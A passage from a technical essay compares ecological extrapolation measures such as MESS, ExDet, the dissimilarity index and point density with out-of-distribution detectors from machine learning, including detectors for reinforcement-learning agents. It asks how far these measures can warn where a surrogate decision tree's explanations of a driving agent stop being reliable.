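P's time gap is 2.08 seconds, slightly below the recorded range of 2.25 to 2.7. If the agent controls its time gap, P is unusual and should get a high Shape score, although 431% seems extreme for a difference of less than a fifth of a second. As with ExDet's score for Q, the score is this high because the five states lie almost on a straight line. If the agent instead reacts to speed and gap separately, DI's result makes more sense.

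R shows the same effect on a smaller scale. By ordinary distance, its nearest neighbour is the car at the same speed with a gap 2 metres longer. By Mahalanobis distance, the cars at 8 and 16 metres per second are closer, because R lies exactly halfway between them and the line joining them runs almost parallel to the trend.

### Hulls based on prediction variance

Some statistical models provide their own measure of distance from the data. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated average response at x is

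σ² × ( 1/n + D²(x) / (n − 1) ),

where n is the number of reference points, σ² is the variance of the noise and D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average. The estimate becomes less certain as x moves away from the centre of the data.

A hull based on this variance includes every point whose variance is no higher than the highest among the reference points. Conn and colleagues proposed in 2015 that ecologists extend this hull to other statistical models whose prediction variance they can calculate. For a linear regression on speed and gap, the hull is the same ellipse that ExDet uses for combinations, so R is inside and P and Q are outside. Unlike ExDet, the hull method also applies the ellipse to points outside the sampled ranges. It shares the ellipse's weakness, so it would include the middle of the roundabout.

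The hull depends on which variables the model uses. If the regression includes only speed, the variance at Q is lower than at the fastest recorded car, so Q is inside the hull. The variance at Q is low because the model has no information about the gap.

Variance is less useful for trees. A single decision tree has no such formula. People often measure a random forest's uncertainty by how much its trees disagree. This disagreement stops growing outside the range of the data, because each tree repeats the prediction of its outermost leaf. Meyer and Pebesma give an invented example in which a random forest's prediction interval stays equally wide beyond the data while the prediction itself becomes very wrong. They recommend reporting the disagreement alongside DI, because it can reveal other problems, such as predictions that are sensitive to small changes in the data.

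### The dispute over weighting

The main disagreement about DI concerns its second step, which weights each variable by its importance in the model. Meyer and Pebesma measure importance by shuffling one variable's values and recording how much the model's error increases. A variable the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero.

Weighting is most useful when there are many variables. Suppose that two states are described by 50 standardised variables, have the same speed and are 10 units apart, a typical distance if the variables are independent. Changing one state's speed by three standard deviations increases the distance only to √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. Even a large change in an important variable can therefore have little effect on the distance when most of the distance comes from variables that don't affect the prediction. Weighting reduces the influence of those variables.

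Meyer and Pebesma tested this on a simulated map of Europe for which they knew the true error everywhere. The correlation between DI and the size of the error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without. The test favoured weighting because the simulated response depended on only six of the model's 19 climate variables. The model was also very accurate, so it probably relied on much the same variables as the simulated response did. A small tree fitted to an agent, however, may leave out variables that strongly affect the agent's actions.

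The ecologists who developed Shape object that weights can distort distances and make them depend on the type of model and its settings. This is impractical for researchers who combine several models, because the same place could be close to the data under one model and far from it under another. Schumacher and colleagues consider this dependence reasonable, because models that rely on different variables make different predictions, so the measure of support should differ too.

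This argument holds for the model's own predictions but is weaker for explanations of an agent. Suppose the engineers use the tree that splits only on speed. Shuffling the gap doesn't change its predictions, so the gap gets a weight of zero. Q is now inside the area, because its speed is only 2 metres per second from the nearest recorded speeds.

| Weights for speed and gap | Q's DI | Threshold | Q |
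|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.44 | Outside |
| 2 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | Outside |
| 3 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Inside |
| Speed only | 0.25 | 0.50 | Inside |
| Gap only | 0.09 | 0.37 | Inside |

The tree that splits only on the gap also accepts Q as familiar, although the two trees predict different actions for the agent there.

The gap tree would also accept a car travelling at 45 metres per second with a 50-metre gap, giving the car a DI of 0.19. The tree ignores speed, but the agent may react to it. Importance measured on the reference data reflects the variables the model used there, and those variables may not be enough elsewhere.

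Weights can also carry over a model's mistakes. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model relies on misleading variables, point density does too. If a surrogate of the Pong agents used only the ball's position, the weighted index would not detect that the enemy paddle had been hidden, the change that made the agents fail.

Weighting requires choosing how to measure importance, and different methods give different areas of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma recommend the most accurate method for the model being used, but concede that weighting has no formal statistical justification. When DI uses the Mahalanobis distance, nonzero weights make no difference, because the code calculates the correlations from the weighted data and the weights cancel out.

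Removing the weights doesn't make DI neutral either, since it still depends on how the engineers express each variable. If they replace speed with its square, which is roughly proportional to braking distance, a tree can still group the recorded states as before, but P's unweighted DI rises from 0.38 to 0.66.

Users can switch the weights off or supply their own, and Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set them before any model exists. For a surrogate, it would make sense to calculate DI both with and without the tree's weights. A state that passes with the weights but fails without them, as Q does, differs from the recorded states mainly in variables the tree hardly uses. The engineers could then check whether the agent uses those variables.

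## Whether ecologists' warnings predict model error

An extrapolation measure can mark the point beyond which the cross-validated error no longer applies, so that readers know not to rely on a surrogate's usual fidelity there. It can also rank predictions by likely error, so that readers trust a prediction at a DI of 0.8 less than one at 0.4. Ranking is harder because a model's error doesn't always increase with distance from its data.

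To test either use, researchers need the correct answers in places where the model had no data. Ecologists seldom have these answers for real species, so most tests use invented species, for which the true habitat suitability is known everywhere.

### Setting flagged predictions to zero

The ecologists who developed Shape tested it on 760 virtual species. The species differed in how wide a range of climates they tolerated, whether they had spread to all the places that suited them, and whether their sample contained 20 or 100 records. The ecologists fitted six algorithms to each species, which gave 4,560 models, and predicted suitability for 584,521 cells worldwide. They set the prediction to zero wherever a measure flagged unacceptable extrapolation.

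This cut the average root-mean-square error from 0.248 to 0.119, on a suitability scale of 0 to 1. MESS, ExDet, environmental overlap and MOP reduced the error by similar amounts. The area of applicability did about as well or slightly worse, although it gave the lowest error for Maxent models of species with narrow tolerances.

Shape ranked first more often than any other measure, but its developers tested it at a series of thresholds, which gave it more chances to rank first. The best threshold was low for species with narrow tolerances and high for those with broad ones, so a modeller who doesn't yet know how broad a species' tolerance is would struggle to choose one.

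It is tempting to conclude that any of these measures halves a model's error, but the measures only choose which predictions to replace. The improvement also depends on zero being a good replacement. Suppose that the model predicts a suitability of p at a place where the true value is t. Replacing p with zero changes the squared error from (p − t)² to t², which is an improvement only if

p > 2t.

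Replacing a positive prediction with zero reduces its error if the true suitability is zero, however the modeller chose which predictions to replace. It increases the error if the true suitability is 0.6, because predictions cannot exceed 1 and so any positive prediction is closer to 0.6 than zero is.

Most of the world doesn't suit most species, so zero is usually a good guess for suitability far from any record. If an invented species has a suitability of 1 in 5% of the world's cells and 0 in the rest, a map that shows zero everywhere has a root-mean-square error of √0.05, or about 0.22. That is slightly lower than the average error of the original models, and making the map requires neither a model nor a novelty measure.

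Two results fit this explanation. Measures that disagree about which points are novel still brought similar improvements, as expected if much of the benefit came from replacing predictions with zeros. Even higher thresholds, which replace fewer predictions, worked better for broadly tolerant species that had not yet spread everywhere they could live. These species have more suitable climates outside the sample, so a zero there is more often wrong.

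The choice of score matters too. Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, placed 16 virtual species in the real climates of Eurasia and divided the continent into six regions. They fitted 11 algorithms in one region at a time and tested them in the other five. Their main score was the true skill statistic,

TSS = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

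where sensitivity is the share of presences that the model gets right and specificity the share of absences. A model that predicts absence everywhere has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its TSS is 0, the same as for random guessing.

The researchers sorted the test points by whether their climate overlapped with the fitting data, combined familiar values in new ways, or included values outside the sampled range. Skill fell for all 11 algorithms as conditions became more novel, and for six it approached zero outside the range. Five of these six cut off their predictions instead of extrapolating, much like a modeller who sets flagged places to zero. They still recognised most absences but missed most presences. The zeros that looked helpful in the Shape experiment therefore have almost no value when judged by the TSS.

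The other five algorithms, including Maxent and boosted regression trees, still predicted better than random outside the sampled range. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the samples often included one edge of the species' niche, which gave these algorithms a correct basis for extrapolation. They add that no algorithm could estimate the opposite edge without data from it.

An agent's action has no default comparable to zero suitability. If the measure flags Q, the car at 18 metres per second with a 12-metre gap, the engineers could replace the tree's prediction with "keep the current speed", the most common action in the recordings. But the agent may well brake at Q, and how it acts in ordinary traffic is no evidence that it won't.

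The engineers can still withhold the tree's prediction at Q. To find out whether this is worthwhile, they would have to compare how often the tree matches the agent in flagged and unflagged states. If it matches in 95% of unflagged states and 60% of flagged ones, the measure separates good predictions from bad. If it matches in 95% of both, the warnings only deprive readers of correct explanations. The truncation experiment's results aren't broken down this way, so its halved error is a poor guide to what a surrogate's users would gain.

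### Error inside and outside the area of applicability

Tests of the area of applicability come closer to this, because they leave the predictions unchanged and compare the errors inside and outside the area. Meyer and Pebesma chose their original threshold using 972 simulated tasks, which combined 81 invented responses to Europe's climate, four sample sizes between 25 and 100 points, and three random samples of each size. They fitted a random forest for each task. With the chosen threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validated error by only 0.002 on average, while the true error outside was considerably higher.

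The match inside the area is close partly because the threshold was chosen to make it so. It is also an average, so individual tasks can deviate in either direction. The higher error outside the area is more persuasive, because the threshold was not chosen to produce it.

Schumacher and colleagues later tested the threshold from the published version of the method. They drew 100 points across Europe at random, then another 100 in ten tight clusters, and fitted a random forest to each sample. For the random sample, the true error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area. For the clustered sample, it was 0.11 and 0.078.

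The table compares these results with those from one task that Meyer and Pebesma examined in detail. All figures are root-mean-square errors for a response between 0 and 1. The two approximate values follow from the other errors and the share of the map inside each area, which was 90.1% for the random sample and 96.1% for the clustered one.

| Test | Cross-validated | Whole map | Inside the area | Outside the area |
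|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Pebesma, 50 random points | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Schumacher and colleagues, 100 random points | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | about 0.3 |
| Schumacher and colleagues, 100 clustered points | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | about 0.4 |

In all three tests, the error outside the area was several times the error inside it. Meyer and Pebesma's figures imply that the 4% or so of the map outside the area contributed roughly half of the total squared error. Their model's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97 inside the area and 0.16 outside it.

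The cross-validated error was a good estimate of the error inside the area for both random samples. For the clustered sample, it was too high inside the area and much too low for the 4% of the map outside it. Because it happened to match the error over the whole map, checking only the whole map would not have revealed either problem.

Meyer and Pebesma also tried a clustered sample, with ten points around each of 50 locations. Random folds gave a cross-validated error of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave a cross-validated error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was therefore close to the true error within its own area. This single example supports the idea that an area of applicability should be interpreted together with the folds used to compute it.

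These tests support using the boundary to mark where the cross-validated error stops applying, at least when the model is a good one. But the tests are less independent than they look, because Schumacher and colleagues generated their response from the same six climate variables, with the same settings, as Meyer and Pebesma's detailed example. The other responses among the 972 tasks came from the same method with different settings. Every response was a smooth function of variables available to the model. A surrogate might also make large errors inside the area if the agent switches abruptly between actions or reacts to something missing from the recorded state.

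### Ranking predictions by error

In the same detailed example, DI had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, which is good evidence that it can rank predictions. But that correlation includes the places outside the area, where errors were much larger. A measure could get a high correlation by separating those places from the ones inside, even if it ranked the ones inside poorly. The disagreement among the forest's trees had a different spatial pattern from the error.

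Schumacher and colleagues looked only inside the area of applicability, which is a harder test. They used cross-validation to fit one curve that predicts error from the dissimilarity index (DI) and another from point density, then compared each curve with the true error at map locations with the same DI or density.

| Sample | Measure | R² | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DI | 0.57 | 0.013 |
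| Random | Density | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| Clustered | DI | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Clustered | Density | 0.71 | 0.020 |

Density predicted the error better than DI in both samples, though its typical miss was only slightly smaller in the random sample. Even inside the area, places with few similar reference points had errors above the cross-validated figure, while well-covered places had errors well below it. For the clustered sample, the DI curve underestimated the error at high DI, where a warning matters most. The density curve greatly overestimated the error in some regions.

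The R² values describe averages over many places with a similar DI or density. Errors at individual places varied much more, particularly where density was low, so density predicts the error at a single place much less well than an R² of 0.74 might suggest. For a surrogate tree, the equivalent claim would be that it is wrong more often in sparsely covered states, which doesn't establish that it is wrong in any particular one.

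Both teams expect warnings to predict error less well for weaker models, because missing variables or noise would cause more of the error than gaps in the data. A small surrogate's simplicity is another source of error. Burger's straight-line surrogates fitted worst in the middle of their data, beside the points they were meant to explain. A ranking by distance or density would have placed the poorly fitted points among the safest.

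### The cane toad models and their physiological target

Elith and colleagues introduced MESS in a study of cane toads that is probably the closest parallel in ecology to a surrogate and its agent. They compared 24 species distribution models, fitted to records of the toad, with a model of its physiology. The physiological model uses the climate to calculate how active adult toads can be and whether ponds last long enough and stay warm enough for tadpoles to develop. It uses no records of where toads live, yet it matches their known distribution well. Like an agent, it can also give an answer for conditions nobody has sampled.

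The researchers compared the models in today's climate and in a much hotter one. For the hotter climate, they tripled the changes in a moderate projection, which raised average annual temperatures by 2.8 to 5.4 °C. They measured agreement using the correlation between the two sets of predictions, a measure of dissimilarity that gives more weight to places with high predictions, and an AUC calculated with the physiological model's map as the truth.

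Models with a higher cross-validated AUC did not agree better with the physiological model in the hotter climate, as they should have if cross-validation were a good guide to extrapolation. The correlations between cross-validated AUC and the three measures were −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2. The second measure is of dissimilarity, so on all three, models with better scores tended to agree slightly less. With only 24 models, correlations this small are compatible with no relationship.

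Some of this may come from the AUC itself. Elith and colleagues warn that AUC values are not comparable between models fitted to different data, and they varied the places they compared with the toad records. But the result is similar for the seven models that used comparison points from the area the toads could already have reached. Their cross-validated AUC has a correlation of only about −0.1 with the first measure of agreement.

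Two of the seven were Maxent models that differed only in how smooth a response to climate the researchers allowed.

| Maxent model | Cross-validated AUC | Correlation with physiological model, today | Correlation with physiological model, hotter climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Smoothed | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In today's climate, both models' predictions match the physiological model's equally well, and cross-validation slightly favours the standard model. In the hotter climate, only the smoothed model's predictions still match. The data contained no toads from the far north of the Northern Territory, a hot and remote area that surveyors had probably not searched. The standard model therefore fitted a decline in suitability at high temperatures and predicted that much of northern Australia would be unsuitable in the hotter climate. The smoothed model fitted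 the broader trend without the local dip.

Elith and colleagues don't recommend smoothing as a general fix, since an overly smooth model can imply that toads would survive any amount of heat. The same caution applies to surrogates, because a smaller tree may leave out either a quirk of the recordings or a rule that the agent follows.

MESS would not have helped anyone choose between the two Maxent models. It gives both the same map because it uses only the reference data and the new conditions, which were the same for both. DI could differ slightly if the models weighted the variables differently, but this would not show which response was correct. A warning can show that the data are not enough to determine what happens in a hotter climate, but finding out which model is right requires other evidence, in this case the physiology of toads.

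The researchers mapped novelty but did not test whether the models' predictions differed more from the physiological model's where MESS was negative. The study is therefore strong evidence that cross-validation can fail under extrapolation, but it does not show whether MESS locates the failures. The physiological model's predictions about the future may also be wrong. Engineers working with an agent can address both problems by placing it in unrecorded states, observing what it does, and comparing the tree's errors with the warnings.

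### Transfers to new places and times

Studies of real species lack a complete map of where each species actually lives, but they can show whether models do worse in regions with more novel conditions. Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, used records of 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. They divided each species' records into four geographic blocks, fitted Maxent models to three and tested them on the fourth. For each test, they measured how far the test block's climates were from the centre of the training blocks' climates, and how much the correlations between climate variables differed between the two.

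Both kinds of change significantly reduced performance. The separate effect of a shift in correlations supports ExDet's practice of checking combinations of variables as well as their ranges. Removing highly correlated variables before fitting, a common precaution, made no significant difference, so a modeller can't rely on it to make a model transfer well.

Brodie, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions*, used a simulation to track the effect over time. They invented three marine species resembling a tuna, an anchovy and a bottom-dwelling fish, fitted models to data for 1985–2010, and projected them to 2100. Across 252 models, the uncertainty from the species models grew over the century and accounted for up to 70% of the total by 2100. It depended mainly on how far the models extrapolated,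 but also on how well they captured the species' true drivers. Predictions stayed fairly good for the first 30 years, so some extrapolation was tolerable.

The evidence is less consistent for plants that people have introduced to other continents. In Matsui's 56 predictions for three invasive plants, the AUC on the new continents ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, and its correlation with the cross-validated AUC was only 0.12. Matsui also compared the AUC with the share of each continent that had a novel climate. A larger share appeared to reduce accuracy for one species, a crabgrass, but not for the other two, whose AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. Something other than novel climate must explain most of that variation. One candidate is a change in the species' own behaviour. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* reports that models transferred worse for mammals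 that had expanded into climates they did not occupy in their native range.

Feng et al. and Matsui both measured novelty for a whole test region, so their results can show that a model is likely to do worse on average in a more novel region, but not that its errors within a region fall where a novelty measure would flag them. The evidence that errors do fall there comes from simulations. An engineer therefore has more reason to trust a boundary as a warning about average fidelity than as a guide to which individual predictions the tree gets wrong.

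A much larger study of real transfers addressed a different question: whether models transfer better if they include interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Viana, Cardador and Clavero (2026), in *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, modelled 1,158 species with two algorithms and tested the models on independent surveys or in places where people had introduced the species. The driving tree has such an interaction, since speed matters only when the gap is short.

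Transfer was moderately successful, with a median AUC of 0.756, but individual scores ranged from 0.355 to 1. Adding interactions consistently improved the result for 8.1% of species and worsened it for 8.5%. The novelty of the new environment did not significantly predict whether interactions would help (p = 0.061). This leaves open whether novelty predicts the error itself, so it isn't evidence against extrapolation measures. The results suggest that engineers can't make a surrogate transfer better simply by allowing it more complicated rules.

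Matsui also examined whether a model's success on one new continent predicts its success on another. Across 36 pairs of predictions, each pair made by one model on two new continents, the higher and lower AUC had a correlation of 0.63. Sorting each pair into a higher and a lower score creates a correlation by itself, about 0.47 for unrelated scores drawn from the same bell curve, so the 0.63 is not directly comparable with the 0.12 for cross-validation. A second measure, which compares the transferred model's map with that of a model fitted on the new continent, gave a more convincing correlation of 0.83.

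The equivalent test for a surrogate would be to fit the tree on one set of roads, score it on a second set with different traffic, and use that score to judge how it might do on a third. This test requires recordings of the agent on the second set, but unlike a distance measure, it compares the tree's predictions with what the agent does.

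## How AI research detects unfamiliar inputs

AI researchers have worked on a similar problem, mostly for image classifiers. A neural network trained to label photographs as cats or dogs will also give one of those labels to a photograph of an airplane. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag such inputs. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs are not flagged. They evaluate the score itself by its AUROC, another name for the AUC. Here it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5.

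### Four kinds of score

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier turns each input into a probability for every class, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

s(x) = max p(y = c | x), over all classes c.

One method treats an input as suspicious when the network's highest output probability is low. It can be applied to an agent whose network assigns probabilities to actions. If the network assigns 90% to "keep speed" in one state, but 40%, 35% and 25% to three actions in another, only the second state looks suspicious. Variants use the entropy of all the probabilities, or the raw outputs from which the network calculates them.

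A second family looks inside the network. Just before its output, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called features, which it has learned during training. One common method averages the features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average:

s(x) = min (e(x) − m_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − m_c), over all classes c,

where e(x) is the list of features, m_c the average for class c, and C the covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance that ExDet uses, with one centre per class instead of a single centre. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses it as a baseline together with the distance to the nearest training examples, which is the basis of the dissimilarity index.

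Ensemble methods train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree. The usual formula is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose two networks both give 50% to "brake" and 50% to "keep speed". Both terms are 1 bit, so the difference is 0; each network is uncertain, but their predictions are identical. If one network instead gives 100% to "brake" and the other gives 100% to "keep speed", the difference is 1 bit. Researchers interpret such disagreement as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

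The fourth family models the inputs directly, without a classifier. Kernel density estimation adds up a small bump around each of the n reference points:

p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where K is the shape of the bump, h its width and d the number of variables. The score is −log p(x). If K is flat inside a fixed radius and zero outside, the sum just counts the reference points within that radius, as the local point density does. Larger generative models estimate densities for images, and autoencoders instead compress an input, rebuild it and use the error as the score.

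| Family | Suspicious when | Closest ecological measure |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | No class has a high probability | None |
| Distance in features | The input is far from class centres or training examples | ExDet's combination score, DI, Shape |
| Ensemble disagreement | Separately trained networks give different answers | Disagreement among a random forest's trees |
| Density | Few training inputs lie nearby | Local point density |

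### Learned features and separate datasets

Ecologists use some of the same formulas but apply them to named variables. When MESS flags a car for its speed, a reader knows what is unusual about it, but a reader learns very little from a warning that feature 212 of a network is unusually high. The network's features also depend on the task it learned, so distances between them weight some aspects of the input more than others, much as the DI weights variables by their importance.

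AI researchers also evaluate their methods differently from ecologists. Ecologists test their measures on a map where conditions change gradually and check whether the error rises with distance from the data. AI researchers usually take a classifier trained on one set of images and test whether a detector can separate that set from another. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, uses two collections that resemble the training images ("near" out-of-distribution) and two that are very different ("far" out-of-distribution). An ensemble of networks was clearly better than a single network at detecting images from the far collections.

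Such a test scores a detector on how well it tells two collections apart, whether or not the model makes mistakes on the second one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the resulting AUROC depends on both the quality of the measure and the kind of shift the researchers chose. The collections can also be faulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that in some widely used test sets, more than half the supposedly unfamiliar images showed objects from the classifier's own classes.

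### The objection that the methods answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and cleaner test sets cannot repair these methods. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Confidence scores instead measure the network's uncertainty about which familiar label to give, and feature distances measure how unusual its representation of the input is. Either the uncertainty or the distance can be low for an input unlike any in its training data.

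In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks do not separate cats from dogs, so the network represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. In a similar test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

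The researchers also tested 14 larger networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The largest network still accepted 56.2% of the images in the hardest collection. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source with every confidence score the researchers used, which is no better than guessing at random.

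Uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs too. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. The confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An agent's states are ambiguous in the same way whenever two actions are equally good.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest collection was more than 0.05 below perfect. They call this error irreducible, although strictly it is a limit only for linear classifiers. Another part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions in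 the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

Ensembles have a different weakness, which is that their disagreement reflects how much the training data leave open. It therefore shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, detection got worse as the researchers added training data, falling toward the level of a single network. This is compatible with the result in *probly*, because an ensemble can beat a single network on a smaller dataset and lose its advantage on a larger one.

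Density models seem to avoid the problem, since they describe the familiar inputs directly. But the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a density model gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly has an AUROC of about 0.86 as a detector. A model centred absurdly far to the left fits them terribly, yet reaches 0.92, because it treats every higher value as more suspicious. If the unfamiliar data were centred on −2 instead, the first model would still score 0.86 and the second would score 0.08.

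Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps it detect later ones only when they resemble those examples. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

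Balachandran replies to this argument and calls the two findings complementary. A detector on a collection of scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, because memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, were in the data used to train the network and fit the detector. Retraining without the memos corrected this flaw in the test and raised the AUROC to 0.911. But in 19 settings without such flaws, no detector fitted only to familiar data matched a classifier that had seen both kinds of input, which separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. In the hardest setting, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the classifier.

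*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection, on the grounds that it directly measures the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues dispute that uncertainty measures knowledge, since a network can classify a dog with high confidence even if it was never trained on dogs.

### Whether the objection reaches envelope measures

MESS, ExDet and the unweighted DI do not depend on what a model has learned. A car at 45 metres per second is outside the recorded range of speeds even if neither the tree nor the agent uses speed. These measures therefore avoid the problem of the dogs that looked like cats, as long as the engineers recorded the variable that changed.

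The weighted DI is more likely than the unweighted one to miss unfamiliar inputs, because it ignores the gap if the tree does. Similarly, a network may represent a dog much like a cat if it never needed to tell them apart. The features that are useful for detection differ from one unfamiliar collection to the next, which suggests that no single set of weights will suit every shift. This is another reason to calculate the DI both with and without weights.

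The objection about the question itself is weaker here, because someone reading a surrogate's explanation needs to know whether data support the surrogate at a given state, not whether the state comes from a different distribution. Suppose a near-collision happens once in 100,000 states of ordinary traffic and the recordings contain none. It comes from the same distribution as the recordings, but the tree has no data there, so a warning is right. A car at 12 metres per second with a 28-metre gap on a new road comes from a different distribution, but it closely resembles a recorded state and needs no warning. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, which looks for inputs that differ greatly from the rest of the data, whether or not the distribution has changed. Envelope measures are closer to outlier detection.

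They still involve a similar leap, from "far from the data" to "probably wrong", which the simulations of invented species support only on average.

### Detectors for agents

Unlike an image classifier, an agent takes actions that help determine what it observes next. The sequence of states can be abnormal even when each state in it looks normal.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of warning signals for agents. The agent, Pensieve, chose the download quality for each piece of a video, and a simple rule took over whenever a signal gave a warning. The three signals were unfamiliar network speeds, disagreement among five separately trained agents, and disagreement among five estimates of the agent's future reward. Across 30 combinations of training conditions and different test conditions, all three improved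 on the unprotected agent's average and worst results.

Measuring disagreement among agents did worst by far, with a mean result below that of choosing the quality at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. The agents disagreed even in familiar conditions, so the threshold had to be set high, and the method missed real problems. An ensemble of surrogate trees could have the same weakness, since trees with the same fidelity can split on different variables. The detector for unfamiliar network speeds had the best mean result and the best worst case. It took less than eight seconds to train, while each extra agent took about eight hours.

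Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew ran a more systematic test in *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026). They trained one agent to land a spacecraft in the game LunarLander, where the state is eight numbers such as position, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through new episodes. Five faults altered the recorded observations. The other four acted on the game during play, so they also changed which states the agent reached.

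| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps until its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the observations | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
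| Every movement is exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Exaggeration grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The window detector summarises the last few states with averages, spreads and similar statistics. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. It draws several predictions and scores the transition by the error of the closest prediction. PEDM had the highest mean AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, followed by the window detector at 0.839, kernel density at 0.730 and the Mahalanobis distance at 0.649.

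Measures of single states are not enough to detect delayed observations, because each delayed state is a real one from a few steps earlier and so lies within the familiar data. Only a detector that compares the state with the action or with neighbouring states can detect the delay, and this was difficult even for PEDM.

The last column gives the average number of steps before an alarm, out of a possible 334. PEDM was very slow because its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, and few faulty states exceeded it. PEDM ranked faulty states above normal ones quite well but would have given almost no useful warning at that threshold, so a good AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms.

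Mittag and colleagues also varied the size of one fault, which is closer to the gradients that ecologists use. PEDM's AUROC rose steadily from 0.608 when they exaggerated the movements slightly to 0.927 at the strongest setting shown. A single figure for "detecting changed dynamics" would therefore depend heavily on the size of the change the researchers chose.

Many detectors give higher scores late in an episode even if nothing is wrong. If researchers compare scores after a fault with scores before it, this drift looks like successful detection. Measured this way, one detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge had a mean AUROC of 0.901. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty episode with a normal one at the same time step, its mean AUROC fell to 0.539. The AUROCs in the table use this stricter comparison.

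The July results come from one agent in one game. In November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reported a larger test by the same team, with 15 detectors and six environments, and ten agents in each environment. The main comparison used the four faults that the team could control properly in every environment, three of which alter the observations. PEDM scored 0.917, the Mahalanobis distance 0.827 and kernel density 0.715. Kernel density had scored higher than the Mahalanobis distance in July, and the number of variables is one likely reason for the reversal between these two simple measures. For a simulated humanoid with 45 variables, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959 and kernel density only 0.666.

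The researchers' new detector had the highest AUROC, 0.958. It compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. A simpler version that uses only the forward prediction had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms sooner, so the researchers recommend it. Much of the gain came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC in a test at medium severity. Including the agent's actions added only 0.010.

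### DEEDEE

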